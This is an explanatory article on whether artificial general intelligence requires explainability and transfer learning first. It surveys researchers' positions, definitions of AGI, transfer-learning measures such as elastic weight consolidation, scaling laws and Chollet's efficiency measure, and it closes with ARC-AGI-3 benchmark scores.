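# Does artificial general intelligence require explainability and transfer learning first? Expert views on the path to AGI

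## The claim and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does only one kind of work. A top chess program, for example, cannot write a sentence. Researchers have wanted to build machines with general intelligence since the field began in the 1950s, but they still disagree about what would count as AGI, which methods would lead to it, when it will arrive, and whether an existing system already qualifies.

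One position in the dispute over how to reach AGI is that it has prerequisites that making today's models larger will not supply. Transfer learning and explainability are often proposed as two of them. Transfer is the use of what a system learned in one task or domain to do better, or learn faster, in another. Explainability covers both a system's own account of its decisions and human understanding of the computations behind them. Serious researchers have written things close to "AGI requires explainability and transfer first", but they do not all mean the same thing by it, and some have claimed much less.

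### How its proponents put it

Świechowski (2022) discussed both problems in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence*. He asked whether deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by tuning many layers of simple numerical units, would lead to AGI, and gave five reasons for thinking they were not ready.

He objects that large networks need huge numbers of examples, whereas children learn to recognise cats without seeing many. GPT-3, then among the biggest networks, had 175 billion adjustable parameters, and nobody has enough examples to train a network that size for every task a person might take up. Even where the data exist, training from scratch for each new task would take far too long.

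Transfer would ease that problem, so Świechowski groups it with analogy and intuition as ways of learning faster. Someone who learns to cook one dish picks up ideas about cooking that help with the next. Someone who reads the manual of an unfamiliar board game can play it if they have met its concepts in other games. He wrote that researchers had made networks transfer learning between tasks in limited cases, but not "on a very large scale", across many really diverse tasks.

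Świechowski uses a photograph of a moon crater to show what he means by missing reasoning. A hollow with its shadow on the left looks much like a mound with its shadow on the right, so a network that relies on resemblance will confuse them. A person may notice a time stamp in the corner, work out where the sun was, and interpret the shadows correctly. A network trained on images without time stamps will at best ignore it.

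People can usually justify what they did, and when they cannot, they attribute it to instinct, impulse or intuition. Świechowski argues that an entity with general intelligence "should be able to provide a similar form of justification". Neural networks are among the least explainable learning programs, and the tools researchers had built to explain them gave only partial help, such as ranking which inputs mattered most. He does not argue that a system unable to justify its actions would fail at any task. He also observes that existing definitions of AGI are based on performance compared with that of humans, so the demand for justification is his own addition.

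Finally, Świechowski notes that an attacker can design an image that makes a network mistake a banana for a toaster. He suspects that a defence would come with full transfer learning, since people use one brain for all tasks and can check a suspicious picture against everything else they know.

In 2022, he concluded only that the neural networks of the time were "not yet ready". He declined to say whether AGI is possible. He did not rule out that neural networks could one day learn many tasks at once, but said that the research was at an early stage.

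Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, goes further, calling large language models (networks that learn to predict text) "inherently uninterpretable" and concluding that they cannot lead to general AI. His other objections are that they risk leaking data, have no cognitive architecture and lack causal and mathematical reasoning. He compares building bigger models to climbing Everest when the goal is the moon. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes him in translation, along with other sceptical Chinese scientists, and traces his remarks to Chinese science news reports of September 2023 and July 2024.

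Zhu's "cannot" is a strong claim, but it is based on all the items in the list together. The statement does not settle whether a model that reasoned well about causes and mathematics could reach AGI if its workings were still opaque. The quoted list also does not mention transfer, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and others have described as central to general intelligence.

The most sweeping wording about explanation comes from *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, a survey of AGI research by Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025). They write that AGI systems "require explainability that mirrors human cognition", so that a system can give the rationale for a decision as well as its outcome. A few lines later, they say explainability will become "a foundational component of general intelligence" if designers build in self-monitoring and self-justification from the start. This is a recommendation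 about design rather than a finding about what intelligence consists of, and the survey reports no experiment in which a system fell short of general intelligence because it lacked explanations.

Qureshi and colleagues are firmer about transfer, saying that AGI systems "must demonstrate robust transferability across domains and contexts". This requirement follows directly from their idea of AGI, which they contrast with narrow systems that fit one kind of data too closely.

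### The third wave and the third generation

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paired the two problems in its plans before the current language models existed. In March 2017 John Launchbury, who ran the agency's information office, divided the history of AI into three waves in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Technica Curiosa.

In the first wave, experts wrote down what they knew as rules, as in tax software. Such programs reason well from the facts of a case but cannot learn, and they perceive the world badly. When DARPA held a race for driverless cars in the desert in 2004, no car got further than eight miles, because the vision systems could not tell a rock from a shadow. A year later five cars finished the course, after their builders had turned to machine learning. For Launchbury, machine learning marks the second wave, in which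 programs find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. These programs perceive and learn well, but he thought they reasoned poorly, and he wrote that they brought no new ability to take knowledge from one domain and apply it in another.

Launchbury's third wave, still to come, would be one of "contextual adaptation". A second-wave program needs 50,000 or 100,000 examples to learn to read handwriting, but a program with a model of how a hand moves when it writes a four or a nine might need only one or two. If someone asks a second-wave program why it labelled a picture a cat, it can report only that "cat" had the highest probability. Launchbury wanted a system that could point to the ears, the paws and the fur.

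On 7 September 2018, DARPA (2018) announced "AI Next", a multi-year campaign of more than $2 billion. It argued that second-wave systems depend on large amounts of good data, do not adapt to changing conditions, offer few guarantees of performance and cannot explain their results to users.

The word "explanatory" has two senses in this programme. The campaign's page, DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, describes future systems that acquire knowledge through "generative contextual and explanatory models". Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, associate the three waves with the words describe, predict and explain, and refer to systems that "construct explanatory models for classes of real world phenomena". These are explanations of the world, like the model of the moving hand. The answer about the cat's ears is an explanation of the system's own decision. A program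 might well have one without the other, and much of the later argument about AGI depends on which one a writer means.

DARPA was not writing about AGI either. Launchbury opened by setting aside talk of machines that surpass humanity, and the 2018 announcement describes the aim as turning computers from specialised tools into "partners in problem-solving". The three waves show that a major funder regarded transfer and explanation as the next things to work on, but not that anyone at the agency thought general intelligence impossible without them.

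Zhang Bo and two colleagues at Tsinghua University in China proposed a similar scheme, with generations instead of waves. They called for a "third generation" of AI in a Chinese review, *迈向第三代人工智能* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020), which appeared online on 22 September 2020. An English version, *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence*, followed (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2023). In their scheme, the first generation works from rules and knowledge, and the second works from data, chiefly through deep learning. Each imitates the human mind from only one side. The third would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power, a combination they call the road that AI must take in the Chinese text.

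That argument makes two separate claims about what is necessary. The authors write that neither paradigm alone can reach true human intelligence. The English abstract ties explainability to a different goal. There the authors argue that AI technology cannot become safe, dependable and easy to extend without "a new explainable and robust AI theory", where robust means hard to throw off with noise or trickery. Explainability is therefore a condition for AI that people can trust, which is a narrower claim than saying it is a condition for AI that thinks.

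Zhang and colleagues, however, give a technical reason for linking opacity with poor performance. They describe a bird classifier in which one internal unit responds most strongly to a small patch of the bird's head, and the network relies on that patch. Pictures of people, beer bottles and horses that contain a similar patch also activate this unit, so the network labels them birds. In another of their examples, a network identified a photograph of the Alps with 94 per cent confidence. After the researchers added noise too faint for a person to see, the network classified the photograph as a dog with more than 99 per cent confidence. They think the "black box" nature of deep learning is one reason it fails to carry over to new cases. If they are right, progress on explanation might bring progress on transfer.

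### AGI and strong AI

What AGI requires depends on how it is defined. Bergmann and Downie (2024) report that there is no agreed definition and collect several rival ones in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer last updated in July 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the term in its charter for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, defines it as intelligence that is flexible and general, and at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. One of the tests he proposes is whether an AI can work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

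A disembodied system that did most office work better than people could come close to meeting OpenAI's definition but would certainly fail Marcus's kitchen test. The definitions also differ over how the system does the work. OpenAI's considers only results, so a collection of separately trained specialist programs with nothing in common could in principle satisfy it. Qureshi and colleagues exclude such a collection because they define AGI as reasoning and learning across domains "without the need for task-specific retraining". Hannas and colleagues, who follow Chinese usage in writing "general artificial intelligence", list "skill transfer" among the human abilities that such a system would equal or exceed, along with planning, creativity and continual learning (learning more after training without losing earlier skills). None of these four definitions includes the ability to explain a decision.

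"Strong AI" is an older term with more than one meaning. Some writers use it as a synonym for AGI. In philosophy it usually has John Searle's meaning, the thesis that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". Searle's thesis concerns consciousness and understanding, so a machine could match people at every task and still not be strong AI in his sense. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun's 2021 survey of 1,032 people in China, defined the term as covering both AGI and superintelligence (AI that has passed humans in all respects).

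Świechowski uses "strong AI" to mean AI that surpasses humans in one given domain. The Go program AlphaGo, which beat a leading player in 2016, would appear to qualify. Zhang and colleagues nearly reverse the term's usual meaning. They call methods "strong" if they draw on knowledge of a particular field, as the expert systems of the 1970s did, and a general AI would be a "weak" method because it applies widely. The claim "strong AI requires explainability" can therefore be about conscious machines, human-level machines or chess computers, depending on who wrote it.

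### Transfer, explanation and causal models

The other terms are easier to keep apart with a single case in view. Imagine a kitchen robot that has learned to make omelettes.

Transfer occurs if the robot then learns to make pancakes in fewer attempts than it would have needed from scratch, because it already knows how to handle eggs and a hot pan. Transfer learning refers to the machine-learning methods that produce this effect, such as pretraining a model on one body of data and then adapting it to another. Świechowski's standard is stricter, because he wants the robot to take up a completely new task with little or no retraining.

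Self-explanation is a system's own account of why it gave an answer or took an action. For example, a cooking robot might say it turned the heat down because the butter was browning. That account is faithful if the butter's colour caused the action, but unfaithful if a timer did, however sensible it sounds.

Interpretability is human understanding of the computations inside a model. An engineer who finds the part of the robot's control program that responds to brown butter, and shows that disabling it stops the robot from lowering the heat, has achieved some interpretability, even if the robot cannot produce a word. Zhang and colleagues divide interpretability research into techniques for explaining a finished network and attempts to design networks that people can understand from the outset. They say it is still open to discussion whether explanations of a finished network match its real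 mechanism, a doubt close to the one about the timer.

A causal model represents what produces what, so it can be used to predict the effects of an intervention. A cooking robot with a causal model can predict that lowering the heat will stop butter from browning, and that opening a window will clear the smell but won't stop the browning. A robot that had learned only that the smell and the browning occur together would have no basis for choosing to lower the heat rather than open the window.

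A robot can have some of these without the others, in most combinations. It might have an excellent causal model of frying but no way to report it, or it might talk fluently about butter while using the timer to decide what to do.

It is true only in the loosest sense that all of these people think AGI requires "explainability", because their demands differ once the terms are separated. Świechowski asks for self-explanation. When Zhu writes "uninterpretable", he is complaining about interpretability, and he lists causal reasoning as a separate complaint. Qureshi and colleagues want self-explanation and propose to get it by building interpretability and causal modelling into the architecture. DARPA's explanatory models are mostly causal models or something close to them.

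### What "require" and "first" can mean

"Require" is just as ambiguous. It can describe what makes something the kind of thing it is, as an aeroplane must be able to fly. It can also describe what people need in order to build it, as the first powered aeroplanes needed a light engine. Or it can describe a condition for using it, as an airliner must pass inspection before it carries passengers, even though it could fly uninspected.

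A property can be required for AGI in three senses. A definitional requirement is a property a system must have to count as AGI. An engineering requirement is one that developers need in order to build AGI. A safety requirement is one that developers could build AGI without, but they should not build or deploy AGI that lacks it. The original sentence contains six claims, because each of the three senses can apply to both explainability and transfer learning.

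| Sense of "require" | Transfer | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A system without transfer is not AGI, however well it performs | A system without explainability is not AGI, however well it performs |
| Engineering | Developers cannot build AGI without achieving transfer | Developers cannot build AGI without achieving explainability |
| Safety | Developers could build AGI without transfer, but should not build or deploy it | Developers could build AGI without explainability, but should not build or deploy it |

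Each claim in the right-hand column has two versions, one for self-explanation and one for interpretability. Different facts would refute different claims or versions in the table, and much of the argument about AGI consists of people answering one with evidence that bears on another.

On transfer, Qureshi and colleagues hold the definitional claim, and no experiment can overturn a definition. A case that the definition gets wrong would count against it. If informed people would agree to call a huge collection of separate specialists an AGI once it did everything a person can, then transfer was never part of what they meant by the term. Świechowski's remarks about data point instead to the engineering claim. A system that reached human level on every task by training on each one separately, with nothing carried over, would refute that claim. His argument is a reason to expect that nobody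 will build one, because the data and the time would run out. The safety claim rests on the worry that a system that cannot carry over what it learned will fail, perhaps badly, when conditions change. Developers could refute it by showing that such a system reliably recognises unfamiliar conditions and hands control to a person, or that some other precaution works as well.

Świechowski says that an entity with general intelligence should be able to justify itself, which is close to the definitional claim about explainability. Any undisputed general intelligence that could not do so, whether or not it was a machine, would be a counterexample. Zhu's "cannot lead to" is a form of the engineering claim, at least if the opacity he lists is part of his reason for it. An AGI that could not faithfully explain itself, and that emerged from a network its developers did not understand, would refute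 that claim.

The same opaque AGI would not disprove the safety claim, and might make it more pressing. Zhang and colleagues come closest to this claim when they say that safe and reliable technology requires explainable theory. Their opponents would need to show that something other than explanation, such as testing, containment or constant monitoring of behaviour, gives enough assurance to go ahead. Evidence alone may not settle this, because the answer depends partly on a judgment about how much risk is tolerable.

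The word "first" adds a claim about order. The Wright brothers learned to steer with gliders in 1902 and flew with an engine in 1903, so they solved control first, as a separate problem. But something can be necessary for a result and still arrive with it. Zhang and colleagues, for example, describe one design that joins a layer for symbols and knowledge to a layer for perception. They expect that if a computer could fuse the two as seamlessly as the brain does, AI might reach human-like intelligence and become explainable in the same step.

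AGI could therefore require a capability that does not have to be solved first. If transfer emerged as a by-product of training ever larger models on ever more varied data, AGI might still need it, but nobody would have had to solve it separately beforehand. In the definitional sense, "first" adds a claim to the definition, because a part of AGI need only be present by the time AGI is. In the safety sense, "first" is a rule about what developers ought to finish before they build or deploy AGI, and the rule could still be right even if developers broke it.

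## What transfer is and why a general intelligence would need it

### The standard definition

Machine learning researchers usually define transfer by splitting a learning problem into a domain and a task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) defines a domain as $\mathcal{D} = \{\mathcal{X}, P(X)\}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs, such as all hotel reviews in English, and $P(X)$ describes how likely each kind of input is. It defines a task as $\mathcal{T} = \{\mathcal{Y}, f\}$, where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers, such as "favourable" and "unfavourable", and $f$ is the rule that matches inputs to answers. The learner isn't given $f$ and has to approximate it from examples.

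Transfer involves two of these pairs. For the source domain and task, the learner has many examples or an already trained model. For the target domain and task, it has few examples or none. Transfer learning uses knowledge from the source to improve the learner's approximation of $f_{\text{target}}$. A simple way to express the gain is to run the same learner twice on the same target examples, once with the source and once without it:

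$$G = \text{target performance with the source} - \text{target performance without it}$$

*A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) uses text to illustrate the four ways the source and the target can differ. The inputs may differ in kind, as when a program moves from English to Arabic. They may be of the same kind but have a different mix of topics, as when it moves from hotel reviews to restaurant reviews. The set of possible answers may change, say from good or bad to a scale of several grades. Or the same review may deserve a different answer in each task, such as negative in one and neutral in the other.

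*Research Frontiers in Transfer Learning* (2019) uses a definition from an influential 2010 survey by Pan and Yang, in which transfer requires at least one difference, either between the domains or between the tasks. This condition separates transfer from ordinary generalisation. A program that has learned to tell cats from dogs and then correctly labels a new photograph of a cat has only generalised, because the domain and task have stayed the same. The program transfers what it learned if its knowledge of fur and ears helps it learn to recognise foxes from a handful of pictures.

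The boundary is sometimes unclear because people decide where one task ends and another begins. *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that transfer learning has no standard technical definition. Some researchers use the term only for copying parameters from one model to another, while others use it much more broadly.

### Near, far and negative transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer from far transfer by how similar the learning contexts are, as *Multitask learning over shared subspaces* explains. Applying what one learned from hotel reviews to restaurant reviews is near transfer, while using what one learned from chess to plan a military supply line would be far transfer. There is no agreed way to measure this similarity, so claims of far transfer are easy to exaggerate. When a network used knowledge from one video game to learn another quickly, the review *Neuroscience Inspired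 Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) described it as "promising the sort of 'far transfer'" that people show, but a sceptic could call this near transfer because both tasks are video games.

The gain $G$ can also be zero or negative. Zhuang and colleagues observe that a violinist learns the piano faster than other people do, while knowing how to cycle doesn't help. Knowing Spanish can interfere with learning French, because the languages are similar enough for a learner to reach for the wrong word or verb ending. Whether this interference, called negative transfer, happens depends partly on how related the source and target are, and partly on how well the learner can pick out the useful part of what it knows. A general intelligence would therefore need both a large stock of knowledge and the ability to set aside what doesn't apply to a new task.

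### Catastrophic forgetting

Knowledge can help with a later task only if the learner still has it, and neural networks tend to lose it. A network's skill depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. When developers train a network on task A and then on task B alone, training adjusts the weights to suit B, including weights that A depended on. Performance on A can collapse abruptly, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

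Mixing examples of A and B throughout training avoids this forgetting, because the weights have to suit both tasks at once. But it requires having the data for every task together, or keeping a store of old data that grows with the number of tasks. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) called the lack of methods for continual learning "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence". They proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), inspired by evidence that mammalian brains protect connections that matter for an old skill.

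The method relies on the fact that a large network can usually do a task equally well with many different settings of its weights. Some setting that works for B probably lies close to the one that already works for A, and EWC steers training towards it by minimising

$$E = E_B + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1(w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2(w_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\right]$$

In this formula, $E_B$ is the error on task B, $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $a_i$ is its value after training on A. The bracket has one term for every weight in the network. $F_i$ estimates how much weight $i$ matters to A, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the added term to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. For example, if $\lambda$ is 1 and two weights with $F$ values of 10 and 0.1 would each move by 0.5, the penalties are 1.25 and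 0.0125. The network therefore learns B mostly by changing the second weight, which matters less to A.

They tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels of every image in the same random order. With plain training, the network forgot earlier tasks. When every weight was held equally strongly to its old value, the network remembered the old task but could not learn the new one properly, whereas EWC let it do both. They then trained a game-playing network on ten Atari games in sequence, scoring each from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). The network learned to play several games with EWC, but without it never learned to play more than one at a time, and its total score stayed below 1 out of 10.

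EWC protects old skills by making some weights harder to change, which also leaves those weights less free to learn. When Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated the digit experiments and added rotated digits, EWC again reduced forgetting substantially but slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. Retention also doesn't guarantee transfer, since a network could remember ten games perfectly and still learn an eleventh no faster than a beginner. The wider problem was still open in early 2026, a decade after the original paper, when Demis Hassabis told Kantrowitz in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy* that a way for large models to keep changing as they learn in use "has not been cracked yet".

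### Measuring transfer in units of data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) developed a way to measure transfer in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained some language models only on Python, a programming language. They pretrained others of the same sizes on ordinary text, mostly from the web and books, and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a limited amount of Python. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much more Python a model without pretraining would have needed to predict Python equally well. They call this extra amount the "effective data transferred", $D_T$.

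Where Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, excluding those that encode its vocabulary. For transfer from text to Python, the constants were $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, $300{,}000^{0.18}$ is about 9.7 and $40{,}000{,}000^{0.38}$ is about 774. Multiplying both by 19,000 gives a $D_T$ of roughly 142 million characters. Pretraining on text was therefore equivalent to about 475 times as much Python as the model was trained on. Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 times for the same case from their measured curves, so the formula matches their estimate to within a factor of about two here.

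Earlier learning helps most when the new task has the least data. With ten times as much Python, $D_T$ rises only to about 215 million characters, and the multiple drops from 475 to 72. A tenfold increase in model size raises $D_T$ by a factor of 2.4, about as much as a hundredfold increase in Python would. Transfer also depends on the source of the pretraining data. When half of it was code in other programming languages, the constants became $k = 210{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.096$, with $\beta$ unchanged, and the original calculation gives about 545 million characters.

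The web text may already have contained some Python, which could explain the benefit. To check, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3 per cent of the text, about the amount needed to explain the larger models' performance before any fine-tuning. If the text had already contained that much, the addition should have doubled the effective data. Instead, it multiplied the effective data by 4.5, so most of the original benefit must have come from text other than Python.

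Hernandez and colleagues also found negative transfer. When Python was plentiful, small pretrained models did worse than models trained only on Python, and they did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data a model of that size would normally need. The researchers call this "ossification". They did not establish whether it affects large models or whether better tuning would fix it. Their formula also covers only one target, one type of network and one kind of training, and English and Python overlap somewhat, since programmers write comments and function names in English.

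### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet makes efficient learning the meaning of intelligence itself. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure takes account of what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the tasks departed from that practice (their generalisation difficulty). In outline, each task contributes

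$$\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is an average over all the tasks in the scope.

Suppose two programs learn a board game that is new to them and their developers, and both end up winning 60 per cent of their games against the same opponent. Program A needed 50 practice games and program B needed 5,000. A test of skill would rate them equal. If both started with the same built-in knowledge, worth another 50 games of practice, the denominator of the fraction is 100 for A and 5,050 for B, so A is about fifty times as efficient. (Chollet's full version measures priors and experience as information relevant to the task rather than as a count of games.) If A's developers had loaded it with a strategy guide, its priors would be larger and its lead would shrink or vanish.

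Chollet wants this accounting because developers can "buy" skill with either unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data. He gives the example of a lookup table that stores a vast number of past situations with a suitable action for each, and responds to a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. Such a table could master any video game for which developers can generate endless data, but it would be useless in a different game. He calls the table's ability local generalisation. Broad generalisation would let a household robot make coffee in a kitchen it had never seen. Extreme generalisation, which humans have, extends to tasks that share only abstract features with anything the learner has met before.

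The ARC-AGI puzzle tests grew out of this definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the latest test compares the number of actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen with the number people need. The distinction between skill and efficiency matters in practice because systems with similar accuracy on such puzzles differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

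Chollet does not present his definition as the only true one, and others have doubts about it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of AGI, warns that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. It also warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them.

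Transfer is one way to be efficient in Chollet's sense, and good built-in assumptions are another. Chollet also treats pretraining quite differently from Hernandez and colleagues. They count their 142 million characters of Python as a pure saving, which makes sense for someone who already has a pretrained model. But that model was trained on text from a collection of 24 billion characters, and Chollet would count anything in that text relevant to Python against the model, as prior knowledge.

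### The argument from new tasks

Why should a general intelligence need transfer at all? The usual argument runs as follows.

1. An AGI must be able to handle tasks that are new to it.
2. A new task comes with little or no training data of its own.
3. A system that has little data about a task can do it well only by using knowledge from elsewhere.
4. If the developers did not foresee the task, most of that knowledge has to come from what the system learned earlier.

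It follows that an AGI must carry earlier learning over to new tasks, which is what transfer means.

Only the premise that an AGI must handle new tasks is part of the definition of AGI. That premise needs a limit, because no system can be good at every conceivable task. Chollet cites a theorem that any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, and points out that people are specialised too. For example, they are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. The sensible reading is that an AGI must handle the kinds of new tasks that people can handle.

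The claim about missing data has exceptions. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, needed about 700,000 training steps of 4,096 board positions each, according to VentureBeat's *AGI is nowhere close to being a reality*. It could train on these nearly three billion positions because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly with very little computation. Nobody has a simulator like that for negotiating a lease or nursing a patient with an unfamiliar disease. Hernandez and colleagues likewise say that many tasks of interest have neither a perfect simulator nor a big enough dataset.

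Built-in knowledge slightly weakens the argument that general intelligence needs transfer. Chollet draws on a theory in developmental psychology that people are born with assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space, and he wants AI systems to have them too. These assumptions would help with almost any new task, but understanding a new tax law also takes reading, arithmetic and some idea of what a tax is, all of which people have to learn.

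Hassabis has made a version of this argument for years. In *AI and Neuroscience* (August 2017), Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick wrote that artificial agents must "build on existing knowledge" to deal with novel situations, as a driver does in an unfamiliar car. In an undated video clip, *Demis Hassabis: Transfer learning is key to AGI*, he calls transfer "the key to actually general intelligence". He says that if he were taught a new board game, he could apply rules of thumb from all the others he has played.

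He also says in the clip that the knowledge must be conceptual, "abstracted away from the perceptual details of where you learned it from". For example, a chess player could use the concept of being surrounded in Go, but not the knowledge that a certain pattern of black and white shapes is dangerous. The idea dates from 2017 at the latest. The *Neuron* review, published on 19 July of that year, suggests that this kind of transfer may rely on representations that ignore particular objects and scenes and encode the relations among them, though it adds that direct evidence for such codes in the mammalian brain was lacking. Hassabis repeated the point to VentureBeat in December 2018, saying that no system could yet transfer knowledge efficiently between domains and that he thought it would take "things like concepts". This is a hypothesis about how transfer works, and the argument from new tasks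 does not depend on it, because a system that carried knowledge across by another means would still have transfer.

By early 2026 he was describing learning as "almost a defining feature" of AGI. He told Kantrowitz that "general" means being able to learn across any domain. That doesn't strictly require transfer, since a system that learned every domain from scratch would meet the definition. But there is too little data to learn them all that way, so in practice the system would need transfer.

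### A system trained on nearly everything

A critic could argue that an AGI would rarely meet a new task, because its developers would already have trained it on nearly everything people do. Chollet's lookup table gives this some support, since he grants that enough data can produce any level of skill at a known task without real flexibility. On this view, how the table worked wouldn't matter if it were big enough.

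Human work involves too many tasks for any developer to collect examples of each one, so even a system with extremely broad training would have to reuse what it learned about their parts. If there were only 1,000 basic skills, and each job required three of them in a particular order, there would be almost a billion different jobs, and real jobs combine far more than three skills. Chollet makes a related point about driving, citing evidence that 30 million recorded situations were not enough for a network to learn the task by imitation alone.

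New software, laws and diseases also appear after training ends, and nobody can have examples of them beforehand. Developers could retrain the system each time, but then they would be doing the adapting. Chollet therefore asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system. People pass this test when they fly aircraft or write software, since nothing in their evolutionary history prepared them for either. Original research is the extreme case, because no training set can contain worked examples of a theory that nobody has thought of. Hassabis's definition of AGI includes inventing a theory as new as general relativity was.

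The reply is convincing for a system with no transfer, but the objection still has some force. The more a system's training covers, the closer each new task is to something it has already seen. A model that has seen a thousand kinds of contract needs only near transfer to deal with another. A system with enormous coverage and modest transfer might therefore meet a definition such as OpenAI's, which asks for better-than-human performance at "most economically valuable work", but it would not meet Hassabis's. How much transfer an AGI needs depends on the definition and on how much of human work is really new.

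### Having transfer without solving it

Some researchers have worked on transfer directly. In 2017, Hassabis and his co-authors wrote enthusiastically about progressive networks, an architecture designed to reuse earlier learning. These networks transferred skills from a simulated robot arm to a real one, which greatly reduced training time.

Hernandez and colleagues studied ordinary language models with no special machinery of that kind. The models learned to predict text and then Python, and the benefit of training on text first grew steadily as the models got bigger. The researchers did choose to train in two stages, which is itself a method of transfer learning, but nobody had to work out which parts of English would be useful for programming. Hassabis later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that, similarly, making large models better at coding can improve their general reasoning, though he said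 he would like "a lot more evidence".

Chollet's view of generality also makes it hard to say what solving transfer would mean. He treats general intelligence as a spectrum on which systems differ in the range of tasks they can take on and how efficiently they learn them. On that view, transfer is a matter of degree, so there is no point at which researchers finish with it and can turn to AGI. People have a great deal of it, and had it long before anyone studied it. The 2017 review says that how humans and other animals achieve transfer at this level "is unknown".

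## How far current AI systems transfer what they learn

### Transfer as a by-product of prediction

Hernandez and colleagues had to train their models on Python before they could measure how much training on English had helped. Large language models can also apply what they know to a new task without further training. For example, someone who wants to sort customer complaints by department can write a prompt with three complaints, each followed by the right department, and then a fourth with the department left blank. The model will usually fill it in by continuing the text of the prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

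GPT-3 made few-shot learning, the ability to do a new task from a few examples, famous in 2020. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports its results on dozens of tasks, with zero to about a hundred examples in the prompt. GPT-3 answered trivia questions, translated between languages, and used an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly, but got only about 80 per cent of three-digit sums and 25 per cent of four-digit sums right. OpenAI's researchers found fewer than 1 per cent of the three-digit sums in the training text, so GPT-3 was not simply repeating answers it had seen.

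OpenAI had not built a component for translating or adding. The usual explanation for these abilities is that ordinary text gives a network practice at picking up tasks. To predict the tenth entry in a phrase book, for example, the network has to infer from the first nine that each line pairs an English phrase with a French one. It can then use the same ability when a user writes a short list of examples.

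The sums also suggest that this transfer was shallow. Four-digit addition follows the same rule as two-digit addition, and a child who understands the rule makes a few more mistakes with longer numbers but doesn't suddenly get most of the sums wrong.

Developers have since added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, often writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Much of the current debate about transfer is over how far these skills carry over to other kinds of tasks.

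### Puzzles and games that models have not seen

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests can measure efficient learning only if the tasks differ from anything in the training data. A puzzle in the first version, from 2019, consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow", turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The second version, from 2025, keeps this format but makes the rules harder, for instance by combining several in one puzzle.

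Making models larger did little for ARC-AGI scores. In March 2026, models that answered immediately still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. Models that reasoned at length before answering did far better. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* describes ARC-AGI-2 as "almost saturated" by the time ARC-AGI-3 came out that month.

The third version replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to find out what each action does, what counts as winning, and how to win. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, explains that about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, played the games first. People can solve all the games. A system scores 100 per cent if it matches the human baseline for the number of actions on every level.

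At first, models could barely play. The early scores below come from a leaderboard that a user reposted on the forum Elektrine, and the later ones come from ARC Prize.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.2% | $2,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | $8,900 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | $5,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its written notes | 62.7% | $26,098 |
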